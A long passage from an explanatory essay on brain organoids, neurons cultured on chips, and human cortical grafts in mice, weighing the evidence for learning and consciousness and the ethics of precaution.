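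Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that DishBrain was "super cool" but not surprising, because neurons in the brain learn by adapting to their input in much the same way. She described the results as simple circuit responses, which seems fair whichever explanation of the learning is correct.

### From Pong to Doom

Cortical Labs now sells a successor to DishBrain called the CL1, which keeps human neurons alive on a chip inside a box. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the CL1 as the first system of its kind on the market. It costs about $35,000, according to Harper in *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play*, and customers can also rent time on one online and program it in Python.

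In early 2026 the company released a video of a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze. Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom* puts the number of neurons at about 200,000, roughly a quarter of the number in DishBrain. An independent programmer, Sean Cole, converted the game's video into patterns of stimulation. PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom* explains that when a demon appears on the left of the screen, for example, electrodes on the left of the chip stimulate the cells. Some patterns of activity in the cells make the character shoot, and others make him move.

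Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'* reports that Cole needed about a week for this, whereas Pong took Cortical Labs more than 18 months. The system plays better than one that fires at random, but it often loses. Kagan told viewers that the cells "play a lot like a beginner who's never seen a computer". Cortical Labs says the cells reached this level faster than machine-learning systems do, and *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* makes the same comparison for Pong.

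A short video is much weaker evidence of learning than hundreds of sessions with controls. In DishBrain, the program that read the cells' activity corrected for uneven firing but did no learning of its own. With a more complicated game, researchers should check whether the software between the cells and the screen accounts for most of the system's performance. The obvious test is to replace the cells' activity with noise, without changing the software, and see how much worse the system plays.

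An experiment with Braille shows how a living network can contribute to a task without learning it. Researchers at the University of Bristol ran a touch sensor over the 26 Braille letters, converted its readings into pulses and delivered them to organoids less than a millimetre across. 张 (2026), in *三个人脑类器官协同“读懂”盲文字母*, reports that a program could identify the letter about 61 per cent of the time from the activity of a single organoid and 83 per cent of the time from three, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. The program learned to recognise the letters, while the organoids received no feedback. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* states that the experiment did not directly test learning in the organoids.

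### Three linked organoids

In another recent experiment, researchers did find a change in the tissue itself. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes how Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team at the University of Tokyo placed one, two or three organoids on chips and left them for more than two weeks to grow connections with one another. Every day for the next two weeks, the team stimulated each network 100 times at each of two places.

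They then asked whether a program could tell from the tissue's response which place they had stimulated:

| Network | Where the pulses went | Where the researchers recorded | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organoid | Two places on it | Elsewhere on it | Still hard to tell apart |
| Two organoids | Two places on one | The other | Still hard to tell apart |
| Three organoids | One place on each of two | The third | Increasingly easy to tell apart |

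The researchers had deliberately chosen places that produced similar responses, so at first the program was right only about half the time. In the groups of three, the responses gradually became more distinct, faster, and more stable. Groups of three that received no stimulation did not change this way.

The team concludes that repeated input can cause initially similar organoids to take on different roles. This gives some support to claim 2 and fits Mountcastle's idea that the cortex starts out fairly uniform and specialises according to its input.

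It is less clear that having three organoids matters. In the groups of three, the two signals started in different organoids and reached the third by separate routes, whereas in the pairs they started in the same organoid and shared a route. Keeping the signals apart may have been enough to cause the difference. Researchers could test this by stimulating two places on the same organoid in a group of three.

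"Learned" is also a weaker claim here than it is for Pong, because the organoids had no task and their activity didn't affect the next pulse. Their responses to two signals became easier for a computer to tell apart, which might be useful to a larger network but didn't benefit the organoids.

### Learning without a mind

Learning from feedback is weak evidence of a mind, because tissue that few people think is conscious can do it. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats, disconnecting their hind legs from the brain. Rats that received a shock whenever a hind leg dropped soon held the leg up for longer. Other rats received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of their own leg position, and did not learn this. The comparison with these rats, a control that DishBrain lacked, showed that the spinal cord can learn to avoid shocks without the brain.

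The structure of the cultures gives little reason to think they are more likely to have experiences than a spinal cord is. DishBrain had about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as the human cortex, in a single sheet with no proper layers. Patel and colleagues note that simple cultures and single organoids usually lack long-range connections as well. If experience depends on signals passing back and forth between distant cortical areas, these cultures lacked the necessary structure. More permissive theories, such as integrated information theory or Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll's hologram theory, might allow them some slight experience, but the same reasoning could apply to a culture that never learned to play.

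Better play would do little to change this. Computer programs mastered Pong years ago, and hardly anyone took their scores as a sign of experience. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, argues that measuring how neurons play Pong can't tell us whether they are sentient, and that no other scientific measurement could either. The claim about Pong is right, but the broader claim is too pessimistic if it means that scientific evidence can't make experience more or less likely. Doctors already use brain recordings to find unresponsive patients who are probably conscious, and some of those patients later confirm that they were.

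DishBrain is more useful as evidence for claim 3. The studies of implants and rewired ferrets did not show whether artificial signals could affect cortical tissue without a thalamus, a brainstem or a body. In DishBrain, grown cortical cells with only artificial inputs and outputs changed their behaviour in response to its results. This is a very small version of what the sheet would have to do, and far simpler than perceiving a room.

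Artificial input may replace a little of what the arousal systems do. Cultured cortical neurons tend to fire in synchronised bursts separated by quiet periods, somewhat like the isolated slabs of animal cortex, and both the mouse and the human cells in DishBrain did this. In 2005 Daniel Wagenaar and colleagues suggested that the bursts occur because the cells lack input from other parts of the brain. Stimulating cultures of rat cortex slowly through single electrodes made the bursting worse. Rapid pulses spread over many electrodes greatly reduced it and made the cells' firing more like that of an awake cortex. Nobody knows whether this would work on something as large as an isolated hemisphere.

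## Cortical tissue grown in a dish

The neurons in DishBrain grew into a flat tangle with no proper layers. Stem cells that develop together in three dimensions arrange themselves into cortical organoids, which are much closer to cortex in structure. Organoids are therefore the best test so far of claim 2, that manufactured cortex can reach the organisation a mind needs.

### From a skin sample to an organoid

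Kosik's *What the Tiny Cluster of Brain Cells in My Lab* describes an organoid that began as a biopsy. Biologists usually start with skin or blood cells from a volunteer. They switch on a few genes normally active in early embryos, and after some weeks a small fraction of the cells become induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any cell type in the body.

The biologists let these stem cells clump into tiny balls and add chemicals that steer them towards brain tissue. *The Application and Challenges of Brain Organoids* gives the timetable Qian and colleagues used in 2016. In the first week, two drugs blocked signals that would have pushed the cells towards other tissues. In the second, a different pair prompted them to form the layer from which an embryo's nervous system grows. According to *The Application of Brain Organoids*, laboratories generally embed the balls in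 a gel and keep them in a rotating vessel, though some don't use the gel.

From then on the cells largely organise themselves. Dividing cells line up around small fluid-filled cavities, as they do in an embryo, and the neurons they produce move outwards and settle into rough layers.

*The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of organoid. A regionalised organoid resembles one part of the brain, such as the cortex. An unguided organoid develops without researchers directing it toward a particular region. It may contain several regions, but they appear in random places, and some appear twice or not at all. Researchers make an assembloid by fusing organoids or by adding other types of cell to one.

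### What organoids reproduce and what they lack

Cortical organoids are consistent from one to the next. *Bioengineered human brain organoids and organ-on-chip platforms for exposure-aware assessment* cites an analysis of 166,242 cells from 21 organoids, in which 95 per cent of the organoids produced much the same range of cortical cell types. The cells developed similarly to those in a fetus. Signs of neural activity appear after about 50 days, and by four months neurons excite one another through synapses.

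After several more months, organoids produce rhythms. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues found that the activity of cortical organoids alternated between quiet periods and large synchronised bursts, much as brain recordings from premature babies do. Scientific American reports that people were unsure what to make of the comparison. Croxford and Bayne suggest that such bursts may prepare the brain for later thought without involving any experience. Isolated slabs of animal cortex and flat cultures of neurons also alternate between silence and bursts, which makes the resemblance to premature babies less impressive. It may arise partly because the cortex in both organoids and premature babies receives little input.

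In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), Henry Greely says organoids "aren't brains" because they are too small and have the wrong architecture. He compares them to a broom closet or stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. A standard cortical organoid has no thalamus to send it signals and doesn't form all six layers of mature cortex.

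The tissue also has no blood vessels, which limits its size. Oxygen diffuses only a few tenths of a millimetre into active tissue. A flat sheet of cortex 2.5 millimetres thick, with nutrients on both sides, would get enough oxygen in perhaps the outer 0.3 millimetres of each face, leaving the middle three-quarters without enough. The pump in the thought experiment would therefore need vessels running through the tissue. Researchers have begun fusing cortical organoids with organoids that form blood vessels, but nobody has built a circulation that could feed a whole cortex.

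The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. The news site F-NEWS's *Biocomputer aus Menschenhirn* (2026) gives rough figures for two organoids that researchers use for computing, and Harvard gives one for some unusually long-lived organoids:

| Organoid | Approximate size | Human cortex ÷ organoid |
|---|---|---|
| FinalSpark's, in Switzerland | 10,000 neurons | 1,600,000 |
| MetaBOC's, in China | 100,000 neurons | 160,000 |
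| Harvard's | More than 1 million cells | Roughly 16,000 |

The last ratio is the least exact, because some of those million cells are not neurons. Even a mouse's cortex has about 14 million neurons. Size alone doesn't settle whether tissue has experiences, as the cerebellum shows, but an organoid this small has no distant areas that could exchange signals.

### Five years in a dish

Organoids usually deteriorate after three or four months, when they are about as mature as a fetal brain in the second trimester, according to The Transmitter's *Five year old human brain organoids aged on schedule*. That would be a serious problem for claim 2, since a human brain takes nearly two decades to mature.

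In August 2026 Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard reported that it had kept cortical organoids alive for more than five years, three times as long as anyone before. *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organoids changed. According to Scientific American, chemical tags built up on their DNA, and their gene activity changed much as it does in a developing brain. Nature Asia (2026) adds that the organoids came to resemble late-prenatal and postnatal brain tissue, with more mature types of neuron.

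The researchers also mixed young and old cells in the same organoid. The old progenitors, cells that can still divide to make neurons, produced mature cell types in two weeks instead of the usual two months, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, so they had evidently retained information about their age.

This supports claim 2 because it suggests that cells can follow much of the human developmental timetable without a body. It also suggests that growing an adult cortex might take about as long as raising a person. The old progenitors are only a partial shortcut, because researchers first had to keep them alive for years.

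The experiment provides less evidence about wiring, because an old organoid can contain mature neurons without the long-range connections of a mature cortex. ScienceAlert reports that the number of neurons fell steadily over the years, although a growth medium that kept them active helped to preserve them. Artificial inputs might also help by keeping the neurons active.

### The assembloid that responds to chilli

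Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford has joined four organoids into a chain that models the route pain signals take to the brain. The organoids imitate sensory nerves, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. Russia's Channel Five reports in *Научат думать?* that the chain responded to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot.

KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) cites Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, who says the assembloid lacks the circuitry to feel pain. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni similarly says that cells can pass on electrical signals without being conscious of anything. In people, even brief pain normally involves several areas of cortex, including the insula and the anterior cingulate, which contribute to how unpleasant it is. The assembloid has only a tiny piece of immature cortex at the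 end of the chain.

That is a convincing reason to think this assembloid feels nothing. It doesn't apply to assembloids in general, because researchers could add the missing parts. Theories also disagree about which part would matter. If Solms is right that feeling comes from the brainstem, we should worry less about Pașca's cortical tissue than about the brainstem organoids that Annie Kathuria grows at Johns Hopkins University. These are only about a millimetre wide after a month, though.

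The thalamic link is the most useful part of the chain for the thought experiment. Researchers reported in 2019 that fused thalamic and cortical organoids grow connections in both directions. A laboratory might therefore grow a thalamus for its sheet instead of imitating one with a computer. Any resulting mind would be evidence for claim 2 but not for claim 1, because the cortex would be working with subcortical tissue.

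### Does consciousness need a history in a body?

In 2020, Tim Bayne and others suggested that organoids might be islands of awareness. He and Croxford now argue that an organoid that can't sense or act isn't a plausible candidate for consciousness.

Croxford and Bayne look for conditions that people with very different theories of consciousness should accept. Owen, Lavazza and colleagues (2023) instead start from three theories and ask what each implies about organoids. Croxford and Bayne object that a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories, that these have conflicting implications for organoids, and that the field is producing more theories instead of converging. They also think we have to work out what consciousness is at the same time as we work out which things have it, using each answer to correct the other.

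Under one such condition, a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has a history of having a body and interacting with the world. This is weaker than Thompson and Cosmelli's view, because it allows a brain to stay conscious after losing its body. Croxford and Bayne argue that bodies and brains develop together, and that signals from the senses and muscles prune and strengthen the brain's connections. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered text might conceivably be able to read, but every reader we know of has had a lot of practice. People who dream, hallucinate or see something when a surgeon stimulates their cortex are not counterexamples, because their brains already had this history.

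Their evidence that history shapes experience is stronger than their evidence that experience requires history. They cite people born with cataracts in both eyes. If surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten, these people have lasting trouble seeing fine detail and shapes, but they do see. The comparison with reading also has a weakness. Every brain known to be conscious has had a body, a brainstem, a blood supply and a mother, so we can't tell from this pattern which of these consciousness needs.

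Still, the argument is strong against today's organoids, because experience has shaped their connections little, if at all. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* similarly concludes that a revived brain is a more likely candidate than an organoid, because the revived brain developed normally before it died.

The argument is much weaker when the tissue has artificial inputs and outputs, and Croxford and Bayne exempt organoids that researchers connect to robots or computers. But the condition leaves open how much interaction is enough. A sheet that had controlled a virtual body throughout its development would have the right kind of history. DishBrain's short games of Pong hardly seem comparable. Connecting a sheet only after it had matured might also be too late, as with cochlear implants in adults born deaf.

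### Does anything use the signals?

Croxford and Bayne's other condition is that a system can be conscious only if it represents things. Theories as different as global workspace theory and Merker's midbrain theory share this condition. They argue that a pattern of neural activity is a representation only if something uses it as one. If seaweed on a beach happens to spell "dragon", it isn't a word unless it belongs to a system that treats it as a word. Activity in an isolated organoid may look like the activity a brain uses to represent a hand, but nothing in the organoid uses it to find out about a hand or to move one.

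Croxford and Bayne make the same reply to the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, who suggested that Merker's theory gives reason to suspect that a working midbrain organoid might be conscious. They say the midbrain matters to Merker because it combines information about the body and the world, and a midbrain organoid would have no such information to combine.

Artificial inputs and outputs weaken this argument too, but only if the tissue itself uses the signals. The Braille organoids, which Ferreira (2026) also covers in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, would not meet this condition, because only a computer program used their activity. DishBrain's cells came closer, since their activity changed what they received next, which is at least a simple form of use. A sheet that used activity in one area to steer its virtual body towards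 a chair would meet the condition much more clearly.

Some theories don't accept the condition. Integrated information theory doesn't require representation, and Koch has suggested that some organoids might have enough integrated information to be conscious. Croxford and Bayne reply that this theory also allows thermostats to be conscious, so anyone who takes precautions for organoids on this basis should take them for thermostats too. That is a fair reply to integrated information theory, but less so to someone who thinks that pain is simply a certain kind of activity in living neurons. This person has no reason to worry about thermostats, but might reasonably worry about an organoid whose activity came to resemble that of a brain in pain.

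### Eight tests with pulses

Croxford and Bayne note that doctors have a test for consciousness that uses unexpected sounds, which an organoid can't hear. In November 2026, Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of global workspace theory, proposed in the journal *Neuron* to send electrical pulses directly into the tissue instead, let it learn a pattern, and then break the pattern. They describe eight tests of increasing difficulty. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, says that Melloni does not think today's organoids are conscious but wants tests ready in case later ones are.

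Melloni and Dehaene explain the idea with syllables. After hearing "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" many times, a listener expects "bu" at the end, so a fifth "ba" comes as a surprise. For an organoid, let A be a pulse at one electrode and B a pulse at another. Each trial has five pulses, and one sequence is much more common than the other:

| Usual sequence | This trial | Local pattern (within the trial) | Global pattern (across trials) |
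|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | Kept | Kept |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | Broken | Broken |
| AAAAB | AAAAB | Broken | Kept |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | Kept | Broken |

A network can detect a local violation through adaptation alone. After four pulses of A, the neurons that respond to A respond less, while those that respond to B still respond fully, so B gets a larger response. Adaptation can't explain a larger response to the last row, where the final pulse is another A. For that, the network must have kept some trace of the earlier trials. Another test is to leave out an expected pulse. If the tissue responds when the pulse should have come, the response can't be a direct effect of stimulation.

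In people, awareness seems to matter more for detecting global violations than local ones. Marti, Thibault and Dehaene (2014), in *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, found that the brain's early response to local violations was the same when a visual task distracted people from the sounds. They also cite evidence that people need to be aware of global patterns to detect them. In *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, volunteers simply listened, and their pupils widened more at global violations only if they had consciously worked out the rule. A brain response to global violations predicts recovery among patients who can't communicate, according to *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness*.

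### What passing or failing would show

Passing the easier tests would show very little, because loose neurons in a dish can already do something similar. In *Deviance detection and regularity sensitivity in dissociated neuronal cultures*, Zhang, Yaron and colleagues (2025) separated cortical cells from rat embryos, put about 38,000 of them on a chip and gave them 600 pulses, one every half second. Nine out of ten pulses came at one place and the rest at another. The cells responded more strongly to the rare pulses. Tiredness from the frequent pulses could have explained this, so the researchers also spread the pulses evenly over ten places. Pulses at each place were then just as rare, but no place was more common than the others. The cells responded less strongly to these pulses, so rarity alone did not explain their response in the first test.

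The cells also responded less to rare pulses that came at regular intervals of 2.5 to 10 seconds than to ones that came at random. Tissue with no layers can therefore pick up some regularities that last several seconds, which makes it harder to treat sensitivity to longer patterns as a sign of consciousness. *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures* (Zhang, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) tracked similar cultures from day 10 and found that nearly all the activity in the youngest cultures was a direct effect of the pulse. The ability therefore seems to require somewhat mature tissue, but the tissue doesn't have to be in a brain.

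Passing the hardest tests would be more interesting, because it would show that the tissue remembers a pattern over many trials and compares new input with it. It wouldn't show that the tissue felt surprised, since a few lines of computer code could detect every violation in the table. *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports a criticism by Hakwan Lau and colleagues. They argue that experiments on consciousness often compare people who process a stimulus well with people who process it badly, so the results may reflect processing in general. The same could be true of global violations, because people who notice the rule have also processed the sounds more thoroughly.

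Failing the test would show even less. The volunteers who never noticed the rule were fully conscious, but their pupils didn't respond to global violations. Mice are presumably conscious too, yet *Parallel mechanisms signal a hierarchy of sequence structure violations* found that their auditory cortex responded only weakly to the kind of violation in the last row. The researchers suspect that other brain areas keep track of the rule, so an organoid that resembled a single area of cortex might fail for this reason. Pain also doesn't seem to require the ability to learn sequences.

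Melloni and Dehaene suggest that characteristic responses on several tests would justify looking more closely at an organoid, but they do not propose the tests as a consciousness detector. The tests would be more useful if researchers first tried them on animals, sending the same pulses directly into the cortex during waking, deep sleep and anaesthesia. If only the waking cortex passed, a pass by a grown sheet would at least suggest that its activity had progressed beyond slow waves.

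### How careful to be

Niikawa and colleagues argued in 2022 that we should treat current organoids as if they were conscious until we know more. Croxford and Bayne think this goes much too far. They would require "reasonable suspicion", which means that consciousness is a realistic possibility on assumptions most experts share. Newborn babies, many animals and some patients with brain damage meet this standard, but in their view isolated organoids don't.

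In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch defends an intermediate position, proportionate precaution. He argues that if there is a realistic possibility that something can feel, we should take precautions that match the risk, even while experts disagree. Panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, would decide which precautions are proportionate. For organoids, he suggests that a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles would be enough to make sentience a realistic possibility. This rule doesn't obviously cover a sheet of cortex that gets its arousal signals from a computer. But if those signals had the same effect on the cortex, it would be odd to ignore them because they came from a computer.

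In 2025 Pașca brought together scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists for two days at Asilomar in California, where a meeting had drawn up guidelines for genetic engineering 50 years earlier. They discussed whether organoids could feel pain or become conscious, and who, if anyone, should regulate the research. According to KIOS, the bioethicists tended to emphasise safeguards, such as making sure that donors agree to this use of their cells, while the scientists and patient advocates often stressed the need to find cures quickly. Everyone agreed on keeping the public informed. Pașca had wanted only to start a discussion, and the meeting didn't produce rules. Melloni, who was there, now supports an international body to regulate the field.

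The patient advocates have a strong argument. Pașca's laboratory has used organoids to develop a possible treatment for a rare cause of autism and epilepsy, and delaying such work would harm people who are certainly conscious to protect tissue that almost certainly isn't. Restrictions on organoid research could harm animals as well. Undark reports that the US Food and Drug Administration announced in 2025 that it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug safety tests, and a rat is far more likely to feel pain than a cortical organoid. The organoid researcher Jürgen Knoblich told Leopoldina (2025), Germany's national academy of sciences, that the academy's working group had found no evidence that organoids feel pain and no properties that would entitle them to protection.

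These drawbacks are a reason to target precautions carefully rather than abandon them. Most medical research with organoids uses ones that receive no outside signals and control nothing, so strict rules for large organoids with artificial senses and feedback would delay few treatments. The rules would mainly affect biological computing and anyone who tried to build the sheet in the thought experiment. The pain assembloid is a harder case, because reproducing human pain circuits more faithfully makes it more useful for finding painkillers but also makes it harder to be confident that it lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

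## A grown cortex inside a living brain

An organoid in a dish has no blood supply, senses or muscles, but putting it inside an animal can give it all three. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory, which built the assembloid that responds to chilli, has done this in rats and, more recently, in mice with almost no cortex of their own.

### Human tissue in rats

In 2022 Revah, Pașca and colleagues injected human cortical organoids into the touch cortex of newborn rats whose immune systems were too weak to reject the tissue. Each graft acquired blood vessels and grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, and fibres from the rat's thalamus and cortex grew into it. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, some of the human neurons responded.

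The researchers also tested whether the graft could affect the rat's behaviour. They had altered the human neurons so that blue light from an optical fibre made them fire. A rat received water if it licked a spout during blue light but not during red light, which had no effect on the neurons. After about two weeks, the rats licked more when the light was blue. Rats whose grafts lacked the light-sensitive protein did not learn this, so the others were not simply responding to the sight of the light.

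Science News' *Clumps of human nerve cells thrived in rat brains* describes the human cells as functional "in very limited ways", which is about right. The rats' brains could detect activity in the graft and use it as a cue for water, so signals can pass from grown human cortex to the rest of a brain. The whisker test shows that they can also pass the other way. But the light produced the activity used as a cue, so the water experiment doesn't show that the graft computed anything.

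The grafts could not grow much further because human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly than rodent neurons. By the time the human neurons had extended their fibres a few millimetres, the rat's neurons had made most of their connections. Rodent fibres also acquire fatty insulation sooner, and Pașca told Live Science that the insulation forms a physical barrier to the human cells.

### Mice with almost no cortex of their own

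In a study published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues removed this competition by deleting a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cortex and hippocampus. The resulting "apallial" mice develop only 2 per cent of their cortex, according to Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*, and their brains have about half the normal volume.

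The researchers injected four human organoids into the empty space in some of these mice, and they call the mice with grafts "xenocortical". EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* reports that the pups were 5 to 17 days old and the organoids 30 to 60 days old. Two months later, brain scans showed a graft in 25 of 29 mice. In a separate group of 14, the grafts grew to 4.7 times their volume between the second and third months.

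At three months, human tissue made up 91.9 per cent of the cortical volume in the seven mice the researchers measured. The mice had hardly any cortex of their own, so even a graft much smaller than a normal mouse cortex would account for most of the total. Cottier reports in *Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits* that each organoid started with about 100,000 neurons and that the grafts grew to roughly four million in all. The mice were missing about 14 million neurons, so the graft supplied less than a third of the missing number, and about one four-thousandth of the number in a human cortex.

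The human neurons connected with the thalamus and the pallidum, part of the basal ganglia. Some sent fibres as far as the spinal cord in the neck. International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue* reports that the grafts had about three times as many neurons of this long-range type as earlier transplants.

They also contained cells resembling von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that humans, great apes, elephants and whales have but rodents don't. Laboratories had not managed to produce these in a dish. Pașca doesn't know why they appeared in the mice. He suggests they may need distant targets to connect to, or that blood vessels, growth factors or signals from surrounding cells may help.

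### What the graft lacked

After six months, the graft was about as mature as the cortex of a human fetus in mid-pregnancy. It had no proper layers and no distinct areas for vision, touch or movement. In WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), Pașca says of the cells, "They don't know where up and down really is." The graft also lacked many of the inhibitory neurons that a normal cortex receives from a neighbouring part of the developing brain, because the researchers chose not to add them.

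Waves of activity crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second. Farahany and Seth (2026), in *Xenocortical mice*, compare these waves to an orchestra tuning up. The waves looked more like recordings from fetal tissue than like the varied activity of an awake brain. So a living thalamus and brainstem were not enough to give the graft the activity of a waking cortex within six months. The missing inhibitory neurons and the graft's age may each partly explain this.

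The results are mixed for claim 2, which is about cortex that never developed inside an animal. They show that fibres from tissue grown from stem cells can reach the thalamus and spinal cord without anyone guiding each one. But the graft grew mostly inside an animal, where it developed cells that it had not produced in a dish. Anyone growing the sheet in the thought experiment would have to discover what the mouse's brain had supplied. They would also have to solve the problem of layers, which remained even when the tissue grew in the mouse's brain.

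### How the mice behaved

The researchers compared the xenocortical mice with normal mice and with apallial mice that had received no graft:

| Test | Compared with normal mice | Compared with apallial mice |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering explored parts of a Y-shaped maze | Both groups did better than chance | Apallial mice did not do better than chance |
| Learning that a signal predicts an event after a gap | Worse | Similar deficit |
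| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | Less | Less |
| Standing on the hind legs | Less | Not less |
| Pulling away from heat or touch | Similar | Similar |
| Overall pattern of spontaneous behaviour | Different | Different, and closer to normal |
| Walking after five hours of very low oxygen | Impaired, unlike normal mice | Impaired, unlike apallial mice |

Pașca also says that the grafted mice interacted with other mice better than the apallial mice did. All three groups moved about fairly normally. H. Isaac Chen, a neurosurgeon who transplants organoids into rats, told Live Science that mice can get by without a cortex, which fits the older experiments on rats. Detecting any benefit from the graft therefore requires fairly subtle tests.

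The maze result has attracted the most attention. Pașca says the human cells are "perhaps contributing to restoring some of these lost functions", and "perhaps" is the right word. One difficulty is statistical. If one group beats chance and another doesn't, the two groups may still not differ reliably from each other. Suppose that random choices give a score of 50, the grafted mice average 58 and the apallial mice average 55, and each average has a standard error of 3. (These numbers are invented.) The grafted mice are 2.7 standard errors above chance, which is statistically significant, and the apallial mice are 1.7 above it, which isn't. But the difference between the groups is only 3 points, with a standard error of about 4.2:

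3 ÷ √(3² + 3²) ≈ 0.7 standard errors

Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the human neurons were remembering the maze. The graft might help by filling an empty space and supporting the tissue around it, or by releasing chemicals that keep mouse neurons healthy. Neurons in the thalamus often die when they lose the cortex they connect to, so a graft could preserve the thalamus without processing any information. Damage to the hippocampus usually impairs rodents both in this kind of maze and in learning across a gap. The graft was cortical tissue and did not replace the hippocampus, which makes it harder to explain why the mice improved on one task but not the other.

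Kaganovsky and colleagues do not claim that the human neurons were necessary or sufficient for any behaviour. According to EconoTimes, they also leave open whether electrical activity in the graft reached the mouse's own circuits. An obvious next experiment would be to silence the human neurons for a few minutes while a mouse is in the maze. If its performance fell to chance and recovered when the neurons became active again, the graft's activity would be contributing to that performance. If the graft helped only by supporting the surrounding tissue, silencing it so briefly would make no difference.

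The low-oxygen test is better evidence that the graft can affect behaviour. Lack of oxygen damaged the human tissue, and the grafted mice then walked badly, while the apallial mice were largely unaffected. But apallial mice walk fairly well without a graft, so the injured graft was probably interfering with the rest of the brain. It doesn't follow that a healthy graft had been helping the mice to walk.

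### Could the mice suffer without showing it?

Farahany and Seth suggest that being a xenocortical mouse may be like "nothing at all", because activity in the graft looks so immature. They add that some theories place basic experience in the subcortex. On those theories, xenocortical mice could be conscious whatever the graft was doing, and so could apallial mice. That seems a serious possibility, since both kinds of mouse explore and learn, and the argument that children with almost no cortex can be conscious also applies to these mice.

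The bioethicist Andrea Lavazza argues in *When sentience becomes a moving target* (2026) that the usual ways of judging an animal's welfare may fail here, because the procedure changes structures that may produce suffering as well as those that express it. A mouse might suffer more than before, suffer as much but lose the familiar ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

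All three groups reacted similarly to heat and touch, but this doesn't remove this worry. Pulling a paw away is partly a spinal reflex, so it may stay the same while the unpleasantness of pain changes. The grafted mice also spent more time away from the centre of the chamber than either comparison group, which is more worrying because researchers usually read this as a sign of anxiety. As Lavazza says, it doesn't establish that they felt anxious. A clumsy mouse, or one that explored differently, might also keep to the edges.

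Tests that don't rely on a particular expression of pain would help. Rats with arthritis, for example, drink more of a solution containing a painkiller than healthy rats do. If grafted mice chose such a solution after an injury and apallial mice didn't, that would suggest the graft had made their pain worse. The test requires learning, though, so a mouse in pain might fail it because of a poor memory.

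The researchers ended the experiment 177 days after the organoids began to develop. Nita Farahany, a law professor who served unpaid on the study's external ethics board, told WYSO that the researchers wanted to stop before markers of consciousness might emerge. One estimate places the earliest plausible start of human consciousness at about six months of pregnancy, when the cortex becomes ready to work with the thalamus. But Farahany and Seth report that the mice already had substantial connections between the thalamus and the graft at three to four months. Human and mouse tissue were developing at different speeds, so the graft's age doesn't reliably indicate what the whole brain can do.

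Existing rules depend heavily on whether human cells are added before or after birth. Louisiana and Arizona make it a crime to create an animal whose brain comes wholly or mostly from human neural tissue, but both exempt transplants after birth. Guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research are also more lenient about transplants after birth than about adding human cells to an embryo. Farahany and Seth point out that removing the animal's own cortex makes this distinction less useful, because a transplant after birth can now produce a cortex derived almost entirely from human cells.

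They propose that independent experts should review any study that lets the graft mature further, adds other kinds of brain tissue or moves to a new species. Researchers would measure welfare at preset intervals, and oversight committees could stop the study. Lavazza supports this and would also count the harm of creating apallial mice. Breeding them involved killing most littermates with an intact cortex to reduce competition for resources. Emily Jackson, who led a report on neural organoids for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, also calls for careful monitoring of the animals, according to Digi24's *Experiment condus de doctorul român Sergiu Pașca*.

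None of the behaviour so far suggests human-like abilities. Farahany and Seth raise the possibility that the von Economo neurons could eventually give the mice emotions with human-like properties, because researchers have linked these cells to social and emotional life. The link is a reason to investigate, but a few cells of the right shape are weak evidence about what an animal feels. A larger animal that lived longer would give the human neurons more room and time to develop. Pașca told Live Science that he sees no justification at this point for transplanting human organoids into monkeys.

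### Replacing a person's cortex piece by piece

The neuroscientist Jean Hébert wants to put grown cortex into people. In his book *Replacing Aging* (2020), he argues that medicine should treat ageing by replacing worn-out body parts instead of trying to repair every kind of damage in them. Replacing the whole neocortex at once would destroy the person's memories and abilities, so Hébert proposes to replace a small piece with young tissue, wait for the brain to start using it, and then replace the next piece. If functions kept moving into the new tissue, the person could eventually have an entirely new neocortex and, he thinks, still be the same person.

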